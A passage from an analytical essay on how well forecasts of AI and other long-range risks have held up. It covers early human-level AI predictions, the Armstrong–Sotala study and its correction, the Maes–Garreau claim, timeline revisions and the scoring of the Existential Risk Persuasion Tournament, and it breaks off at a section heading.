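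Drawing on RAND's archives and interviews, Dayé (2018) found that Delphi's inventors kept changing its design between 1948 and 1968, and he proposes a social explanation for the changes. A method that changes from one study to the next cannot easily build up a record, because success with one version is little evidence that the next will work. But a lack of scores and a loss of standing could both have had other causes. Kahn's funders and readers never saw a score for his forecasts, so a bad score could not have driven them away.

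## Seventy years of dates for human-level AI, and the Maes–Garreau claim

While RAND and Hudson were describing the year 2000, the founders of artificial intelligence were making dated predictions about computers. The field took its name from the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, and by the end of 1957 one of its leading figures had predicted to an audience what computers would achieve by 1967. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many such predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* The table lists the best known.

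| Forecaster and year | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion, and another writes music that critics value | 1967 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972–1989 |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines cause an explosive development in science | 1978 |
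| Good, 1965 | A machine far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" | "Within a generation", so about 1997 |
| Good, 1970 | The machine he described in 1965 | 1984–2004 |

None of these predictions came true on time. The first comes from a speech that Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave at a banquet of operations researchers, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Their two other forecasts for 1967 were that a computer would prove an important new theorem and that most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. A computer did beat the world chess champion, but in 1997, thirty years late. Despite the missed deadline, Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" in Rapaport and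 Simon (1998), an exchange of emails about the chess forecast, and wrote that he would make them again.

Simon's prediction about machines doing "any work that a man can do" is often dated to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face. That defence is weak, because people could have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines did every job better. Simon wrote that machines would be technologically capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, and in 1980 they were not.

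Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, came closest to stating a probability. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast has a worse Brier score than a coin toss. In 1959 he had guessed that it would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided it happened within a hundred years at all. That guess gives the range in the table.

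The most extreme quotation from the period may be false. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach reported in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser points out that in the article Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could roam the Moon for months. Minsky later said he had really agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who expected success in four to four hundred years, a range too wide to hold a forecaster to. Muehlhauser could not trace McCarthy's line back further than 1977.

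Other scientists were more cautious. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read print faster than a person. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI publications gave no view on the matter, so the famous quotations come from the few people optimistic enough to name a date.

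### The survey of 1972

A poll of British and American computer scientists working in or near AI is a better guide to opinion in the field. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) reported the poll, though AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects AI forecasts, says it is unclear whether Michie also ran it. Of those who answered, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years.

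Evidently the field had become less optimistic, or most of its members had never shared Simon's optimism. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares the poll's 63 answers with the only other collection of early forecasts, eleven predictions made before 1980. She notes that the median answer was 50 years, longer than in almost every later survey, where people typically said 30 to 40. The form seems to have offered only five options, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have had to round up.

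When Grace wrote in January 2015, almost three quarters of the answers could still have come true. The 50-year answers expired in 2022, so only the 42% who chose the last option could still be right. The organisers did not ask how confident people were, so the group cannot be scored properly, but the share of votes can serve as a rough substitute for a probability. By that measure, the group gave a 27% chance of human-level AI by 1992, for a Brier score of 0.07, and a 59% chance by 2022, for a score of 0.35. The second score is worse than a coin toss would get, but it is a much milder failure than Simon's.

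### Ninety-five predictions, one date each

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to judge predictions of human-level AI in bulk. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute. Two MIRI researchers had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Many were arguments or conditional claims, such as that cheap human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Only 95 could be read as giving a date for AI with human-level abilities. In the early decades many people said that AI was impossible, and because that opinion has no date, the analysis left out the firmest pessimists.

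Armstrong went through the 95 and reduced each to a single year:

- If the forecaster gave a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- If the forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the source was a survey, he took the answer of the median expert.
- If the forecaster gave a date only for something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he took that date unchanged.

Phrases like "during this century" called for a judgement about whether the writer meant a range or a deadline.

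These rules make the predictions comparable, but they discard information. Good's "1994 give or take ten years" becomes 1994. A writer who is 90% sure of AI by 2029 is assigned a median of 2029, although that person's true median must be earlier. The 63 answers to the 1972 poll count as one prediction, the same as a sentence in a magazine.

Armstrong and Sotala then measured how many years ahead each prediction placed human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they classed as non-expert. They also graphed 15 predictions whose dates had already passed and found a similar distribution. They concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those already proved wrong.

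The comparison with failed predictions was always the weakest part. It includes only fifteen of them, and choosing predictions that had already failed helps to produce the resemblance. A forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it looked less than 42 years ahead, so the failures were bound to be short-range forecasts, whatever the forecasters knew.

A steady forecast of "twenty years from now" isn't necessarily foolish either. Suppose a researcher believes that, in any year before AI arrives, the chance of its arriving is about 3.4%. The chance that it will arrive within the next twenty years is then always 50%, so the researcher can move the median date back every year without contradiction. But if this belief had been right in 1957, the chance of reaching 2012 without human-level AI would have been only about 15%. Half a century without it is therefore evidence against the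 twenty-year forecast, though not enough to rule it out.

In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) offers a simpler explanation for the cluster. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may settle on 10 to 50 years. Anything under ten seems too soon without a clear path, and anything over fifty seems overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thinks the median date had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

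### The misread column

Four years later, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) pointed out that the study's spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, for example by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority", but not who was an expert. The "expert authority" label seems to cover both experts who relied on their own intuition and non-experts who relied on the opinions of experts. It was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the study's counts of experts and non-experts. Sotala agreed that he and Armstrong must have read the column as a list of experts.

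Because of the mistake, Good, Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared at least once as an expert and at least once as a non-expert, depending on whether they had given reasons on that occasion. Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist whose quotation Minsky disowned, counted as an expert. Grace found only about ten clearly wrong labels among the 95, plus some thirty that were doubtful for other reasons, but she considers that enough to make the result worthless as evidence about experts.

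Armstrong and Sotala actually compared predictions based on authority alone with all the others, and the two groups look much alike. Armstrong later redid the analysis with four groups, using an edited version of the data.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
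| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ. Researchers who set out to build general AI are twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and they resemble futurists more than they resemble their colleagues. Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse" but still sees a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. This range is wider than the original study's, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier 34%.

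The claim that experts do no better than anyone else is therefore no longer supported, but the new table does not show that they do better either, because it lists who expected AI soon, and nobody yet knew who was right. The predictions still disagree widely, since that finding never depended on the labels. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, so most predictions must be far from the truth, even if the spread as a whole carries some information.

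Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument still holds as well. Psychologists find that experts perform well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback and badly on unique tasks without it, and people who forecast human-level AI get no feedback for decades. Many forecasters also reasoned that AI would arrive when computers matched the brain's processing power. This assumes that the remaining work needs only steady effort, like the work that improves chips, and no new ideas. The forecasters seldom argued for that assumption.

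The collection also draws on a narrow range of sources, which relabelling cannot fix. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version and found that 46 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a single series of interviews from 2011–12. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and contractors working with MIRI had assembled the collection. People with friends in mainstream machine learning might have found different forecasts.

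The correction went unusually well. Armstrong and Sotala had published their data, an outsider checked it, and both researchers accepted the result. Kahn's readers could have done something similar with his list. The episode held Armstrong and Sotala to account for their analysis, but the AI forecasters whose dates they had collected played no part in it and faced no questions.

### Just in time to be saved

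Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed in 2007 that forecasters' own mortality influences their predictions. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, he claimed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the "Maes–Garreau point", the latest date a prediction can come true and still be within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the writer Joel Garreau.

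The original evidence for the Maes–Garreau claim is a third-hand anecdote. Kelly heard from Brooks that Maes had collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Nobody kept the data. Kelly did his own small search for predictions of the singularity, a point at which technological change becomes explosive, and found only that many people expect it within their lifetime, which is a weaker claim.

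Sotala tested the Maes–Garreau claim on the MIRI collection. He assumed everyone lives to 80 and checked whether each predicted date fell before the forecaster's death. Of 65 predictions, 31 did and 34 did not. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 did and 27 did not. If people wanted to believe they would live to see AI, many more should have predicted it within their lifetimes.

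The count is slightly biased against the claim, however. Sotala included forecasters of unknown age only if their predicted date was so late that they would obviously be dead by then, which left out those who expected AI soon.

The split also gives little evidence about whether predicted dates cluster near the end of the predictor's life, which is the more striking part of the claim. To test this, Sotala subtracted each person's expected year of death from their predicted date. Only six of 37 people had a gap of five years or less in either direction. The full list of gaps does contain a small bump, with nine people predicting AI in their expected year of death or the ten years before it, compared with three in the ten years before that and five in the ten years after their expected death. With so few people, and with the bands chosen after seeing the numbers, this is only a reason to look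 at more data. In Armstrong and Sotala's published version, twelve of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected year of death.

AI Impacts examined the question by correlating forecasters' ages with their predicted time to AI. If everyone expected AI at the end of an 80-year life, a 30-year-old would predict it in fifty years and a 70-year-old in ten, and the correlation would be −1. In the MIRI data it is −0.017, so age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation. A few extreme answers can distort a correlation in a sample of this size, and one person in Sotala's list expected AI 184 years after his death. But together with the even split, the figure makes it unlikely that fear of death has much influence on published dates for human-level AI.

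The claim may still hold for the technologies it was first about. AI Impacts reasons that if the effect comes from people hoping to escape death, it should be strongest for inventions that could save them, such as copying a mind, and weak for human-level AI, which might do nothing for their health. Nobody seems to have repeated Maes's comparison using data that others could check.

### Who gets into the sample

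A pattern like the one Maes saw could appear without any wishful thinking. Suppose 100 people aged 45 expect to live to 80, and their honest dates for human-level AI are spread evenly over the next century. Thirty-five of them expect to live to see it. If 60% of those 35 publish their view because it seems urgent, but only 10% of the other 65 do, readers will find 21 predictions within the forecaster's expected lifetime and six or seven beyond it. More than three quarters of the published dates would fit the weak form of Kelly's claim, even though nobody had changed a forecast to suit their hopes. This selection bias is likely to be strong in AI, since people who expect human-level AI soon are also more likely to choose the field as a career.

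The habit of saying "twenty years" can produce the strong form of the Maes–Garreau claim, in which predicted dates cluster at the end of the forecaster's expected life. If life expectancy is 80, a 60-year-old who says twenty years picks a date at the end of that span, while a 30-year-old who says the same picks one thirty years before it. The pattern would therefore appear in a sample of mostly prominent futurists near retirement but not in a sample of students.

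The correlation between age and predicted date could be near zero even if the Maes–Garreau effect is real. Older researchers may have become more cautious after earlier disappointments, and their later dates would cancel out a tendency to predict AI within their own lifetimes. The proper baseline comes from shuffling the ages and predictions at random and counting how often the dates fall within a lifetime. When a reader asked Sotala whether his figures differed from this baseline, the answer was that they looked roughly like chance.

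### Kurzweil's marks

Among these forecasters, Kurzweil is unusual in having published dates for many nearer events, so people could check some of his work before human-level AI arrives. Armstrong and Sotala recommend making such predictions, since getting them right is some evidence that a forecaster knows the subject. They also cite his prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as one that can be checked without rewording, though judges may still disagree about what counts as a pass.

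In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 127 as correct or essentially correct, which is the source of his admirer's 86%. The outside reviewer's 7% would mean about ten were correct, so the two counts differ by more than a hundred predictions, too many for all of them to be borderline cases.

Neither number should change anyone's confidence in the 2029 date by much. Kurzweil worded the predictions, decided what they had meant and graded them himself. The outside grader had no stake in the result, but had no agreed rules for grading.

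### Dates that move

Good publicly revised his dates long before forecasting websites existed. Between 1962 and 1970, his central estimate moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait for the machine grew from 16 years to 24. It took Muehlhauser's search through old articles, decades later, to put the dates side by side.

Today's forecasters revise their dates more often, and others track the changes. A comparison from April 2026 covers people who had given at least two dated forecasts of AGI with some indication of their uncertainty, under roughly similar definitions. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their dates earlier, with exceptions such as the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025, the Metaculus community, the forecaster Peter Wildeford, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland all moved their dates later. Only the writer Benjamin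 Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

The comparison's compiler lists several of its limits. He had to treat a "superhuman coder" and the automation of 99% of remote work as roughly the same event. He grouped the forecasts into four dates and guessed at 80% ranges where forecasters had stated something else. He also selected people he considered reputable, and he is one of the forecasters in his own chart.

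Forecasters who follow the rules of probability should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Anyone who expects to be more optimistic next month has a reason to be more optimistic now. A dozen forecasters revising in the same direction does not show that they broke this rule, because they were all reacting to the same new models. But a sharp revision followed by a sharp reversal may mean the first was too large.

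There is a way to test for this before anyone knows the answer. Let p₀ be the probability that a forecaster gives an event today and p₁ the probability he or she will give it later. If the forecaster is consistent, the expected value of p₁ is p₀, and it follows that

E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)].

The left side measures how far the forecast moves, and the right side measures how much uncertainty disappears, because p(1 − p) is the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects. On average, the two must be equal. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%, cuts it to 30%, and then returns to 50%. The squared movements add up to 0.08, but the uncertainty is 0.25 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. One such case doesn't show overreaction, because news can point one way and then the other, but a forecaster who did this on question after question would be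 overreacting. The 2026 comparison can't support this test because it covers few people and only one event, and those people saw much of the same news.

Under Bovens's definition of accountability, forecasters must explain themselves to somebody who can question and judge them. A forecaster who publishes the old date beside the new one, with reasons for the change, has explained the revision, which is more than Kahn did, and readers can question it. But the forecaster has not been judged, because nobody has settled whether the first date was wrong or merely out of date, and changing one's mind about AGI has become so common that it has few consequences.

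Revising a forecast can even be a way to avoid a bad score. Suppose someone puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at 40% for one year and 10% for the next, and AGI does not arrive. If only the last forecast counts, the Brier score is 0.01. If each day counts equally, as on Metaculus, the score is the average of 0.16 and 0.01, or about 0.085. The revision still improves the score, but the first year's forecast also counts.

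## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its first scored results

Forecasters who keep revising can soften a bad prediction, so it is stricter to collect everyone's final answers at the same time and then wait for the outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) did this. It ran from June to October 2022 and collected final forecasts about a month before the release of ChatGPT. Participants forecast the risk of disasters that might kill much or all of humanity by 2100, such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and answered many smaller questions that would be resolved within a few years.

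Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, helped to organise the tournament with Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had produced the first superforecasters. Karger explains their motive in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). After COVID-19 struck, some people claimed to have foreseen such a catastrophe, but he and Tetlock could find no systematic record of what any large group had thought beforehand. Many people cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, but these came from one person, the philosopher Toby Ord.

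### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although some of the organisers' summaries swap the two numbers. The experts typically worked on one of the risks at a university, research laboratory or think tank.

Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the dangers of biotechnology, describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the combined group debated the questions and forecast again. In the fourth, participants could revise their forecasts one last time.

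The tournament had 59 main questions. The organisers later counted 172, apparently by treating each part of a question, such as each date, as a separate question. Karger says the team spent about six months on definitions and needed three pages to define an AI-caused existential catastrophe. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000.

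The organisers paid mostly for things other than correct predictions of human extinction, since no one would be alive to collect that prize. According to Astral Codex Ten, participants could earn money by persuading others with good arguments, correctly predicting intermediate events such as a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange, or correctly guessing what other participants would say.

### Four months of debate changed few minds

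The organisers, who work together as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), published the forecasts in 2023. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2023) summarises them. The table gives each group's median probability of disaster by 2100.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
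| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, despite the money offered for persuading others.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the stand-off is less puzzling if participants did not weigh the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

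That pattern would appear whether the missing feedback made people careless or they honestly believed the danger was further off. Someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2045 should give ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100.

Participants blamed more practical problems. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on one initial forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning.

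The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a particular interest in these risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

The small percentages in the table may also depend on how the organisers asked for them. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An FRI employee said the effect was probably weaker among experts, who had already formed considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers had not tested it on either group.

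### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The organisers published the scores in September 2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises them. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The tests are MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

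| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result can be scored as a yes-or-no question, with each group's figure as a single forecast. The superforecasters' Brier score is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95, and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. The log scores are ln 0.023 = −3.77 and ln 0.086 = −2.45, respectively, compared with −0.69 for a 50% forecast.

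On the Brier scale, both groups look almost equally wrong. The log scores separate them more clearly. The experts gave AI reaching gold level a probability of 8.6%, 3.7 times the superforecasters' 2.3%, so their log scores differ by ln(8.6/2.3), or 1.32. If AI had not reached gold level, the superforecasters would have had a Brier score of 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and the superforecasters would have won by a margin too small to notice.

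When one event given a 2.3% chance happens, that is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since such events happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because the same improvement in large language models lay behind all of them. The superforecasters had also missed in the same direction earlier, on training costs. Their median estimate for the most expensive AI system by 2024 was $35 million, but in 2023 Astral Codex Ten relayed a leak that put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million.

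The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Scoring only the AI questions would make the experts look like the better forecasters, because choosing questions on which technology advanced quickly favours whoever expected quick advances. Lerch and colleagues showed this mistake in their simulation.

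Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile.

FRI reports these results by group and names no individuals, so although the superforecasters' failure on AI is public, no single forecaster has had to answer for it. Tetlock's 2005 study didn't name its forecasters either.

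### Individuals against two simple rules

FRI also compared the participants with two baselines, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either. The organisers explain that many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The first of these reasons makes the result less damning than it sounds. If ten questions each concern an event with a true probability of 5%, a forecaster who says 5% every time is right about the odds, while the no-change rule, which in effect assigns 0%, is overconfident. But there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of the ten events happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score and beats the better forecaster. Only a longer list of questions, including a few rare events that did occur, would reliably expose the rule's overconfidence.

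The averages also hide differences between subjects. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI tests, where scores rose sharply, and made up for it on other subjects. Someone interested mainly in AI would want to see the comparison with the baselines on the AI questions alone.

The participants' median forecast scored about one standard deviation better than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the extended trend. Combining forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If three people give an event 5%, 20% and 50%, and it does not happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.25, an average of about 0.10. The median forecast of 20% scores 0.04. The squared error of the mean forecast always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Here the mean forecast is 25%, and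 its score is 0.0975 − 0.035 = 0.0625. A crowd's mean forecast can therefore never do worse than its members on average, though it can easily do worse than a good trend line.

### Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust about 2100?

The organisers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. They sorted the participants into four equal groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The most accurate group was not consistently more or less worried than the others. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

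With only 38 questions, the tournament could easily have missed a real link between forecasting accuracy and estimates of AI risk. Some of the differences in accuracy are due to luck, which weakens the correlation. If true forecasting skill had a correlation of −0.3 with the estimated risk from AI, so that better forecasters worried less, and skill accounted for 30% of the variation in scores, the correlation in the data would be about −0.3 × √0.3, or −0.16. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15 either way, so a study of this size would miss the link nearly half the time. Dropouts and overlap between questions make this worse. Accuracy on a question about hydrogen prices may also be a poor guide to who understands AI.

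The other problem, which more questions would not solve, is that people who disagree about 2100 can agree about the next few years. No short-term result can separate two camps that gave it the same probability. FRI studied this in a follow-up with 22 people, chosen so that one side put the risk of an AI disaster by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. According to Karger, they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, yet hardly converged. This weakens the idea that the original tournament failed because its participants had too little time.

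The researchers asked both sides how much the answer to each of many short-term questions would change their minds. The best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap by 2030. One question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it did, but they thought there was only about a 1% chance of that, so on average they expected the answer to raise their estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

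The two sides agreed on more than is apparent from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement was about when the danger would come, and forecasts about 2030 are a poor way to settle whether it will come in 2080 or 2400.

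The case for still deferring to superforecasters is that they have shown they can think in probabilities and resist exciting stories, which should help at any time horizon. The case against is that much of their success comes from using past frequencies, and there are none for human extinction by AI. The XPT results support neither side. The choice of whom to defer to also depends on whose track record one picks. In mid-2022 forecasters on Metaculus, which also has a good record, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, against 9% for the superforecasters on a similar question. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33% and lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25% after reading the results.

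A good short-run score is a sound reason to trust a forecaster about next year, but so far nobody has shown that it is a reason to prefer 0.38% to 3% as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2100.

### Paying people to predict each other

A forecast whose outcome arrives too late to score has to be judged by another standard. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback is so slow. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad, Tetlock and colleagues, 2021) had already proposed an alternative. The organiser divides people with good track records into independent groups and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median forecast. The hope is that the easiest way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the right answer.

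A simple model shows when this works. Let θ be the true answer, and suppose a forecaster has formed an unbiased estimate of it, t. She cares about the truth with weight α and about the prize with weight π, so she chooses the report f that minimises the expected value of

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)²,

where m is the average report of the others. Setting the derivative to zero gives

f = (αE[θ] + πE[m]) / (α + π).

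If everyone else also has an unbiased estimate, then t is her best guess of both θ and m, so she reports t truthfully. A larger prize gives her a reason to work harder on t.

Now suppose she thinks the others overestimate the risk by b. Her best guess of m is then t + b, and her best report is t + πb/(α + π). If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will shift her report by three quarters of the error she expects from them. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters have no reason to expect a bias if the others have good track records. But in the XPT, each side had plenty of reason to think the other was mistaken about 2100.

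Forecasters can also be rewarded for laziness. In an example by Karger and colleagues, three people estimate how many people will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They can all say zero without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful work. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who departs from the others loses the prize. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everyone knows that at least one person will do the work regardless, and that all who do the work will reach the same answer. It is hard to believe that everyone who did the work would reach the same answer about extinction risk.

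Private knowledge is another problem because a forecaster has no reason to use a fact that the other group won't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding the fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it (0.9⁵⁰). A team of a dozen, about the size that one XPT participant remembered, has a 28% chance.

The main evidence for reciprocal scoring is an experiment from June 2021. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised one group a bonus for the best Brier scores and another, the reciprocal group, a bonus for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the Brier group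 (median standardised errors of −0.52 and −0.53, where lower is better), and both beat the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group (−0.51 against −0.61).

Rewarding people for matching a skilled panel can make them about as careful as rewarding them for being right, but this finding comes from a panel with a proven record on similar questions and from forecasts that looked less than four weeks ahead. No panel has a proven record on questions about 2100, so rewarding people for matching one might only teach them what the panel thinks. RAND's Delphi panels had the same weakness, because agreement among their members didn't show that they were right.

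In the XPT, participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This may mean that better judges worry less, or that people with unusual opinions are worse at guessing the usual ones, whether or not their own opinions are correct. The second explanation is consistent with the finding that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried the others were. Accuracy on the 38 questions, the only check against reality so far, was not linked to lower estimates of risk.

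### What resolves in 2030

The next large set of XPT questions comes due in 2030. FRI's list includes:

- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%;
- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research and development, the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services, and labour force participation in the OECD countries;
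- the global surface temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and the share of electricity from sun and wind;
- the number of international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, which both groups expected to be about two;
- whether nuclear weapons will have caused significant casualties.

The AGI question solves the problem of definitions simply, by letting Bostrom decide. The result is therefore independent of the forecasters, but it depends on his own idea of AGI and his willingness to give a verdict. The Brier scores will be 0.98 for the superforecasters and 0.83 for the experts if he says yes, and 0.0001 and 0.0081 if he says no.

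The organisers plan to compare accuracy on the questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, and to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold distinctive views about extinction. If they do, that would be the first evidence of a link that did not appear in the results from the 38 questions, although it would rest on forecasts that looked at most eight years ahead, while the extinction forecasts look 78 years ahead.

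## Year-ahead AI forecasts checked in public: the 2025 AI Digest survey and the State of AI Report

One-year forecasts can be checked much sooner than most of the XPT's. AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, and the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, now publish one-year forecasts about AI and check them when the year is over.

AI Digest ran its survey with the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, and asked where AI would stand on 31 December 2025. People could answer between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and every question was optional (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025).

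### Who took part

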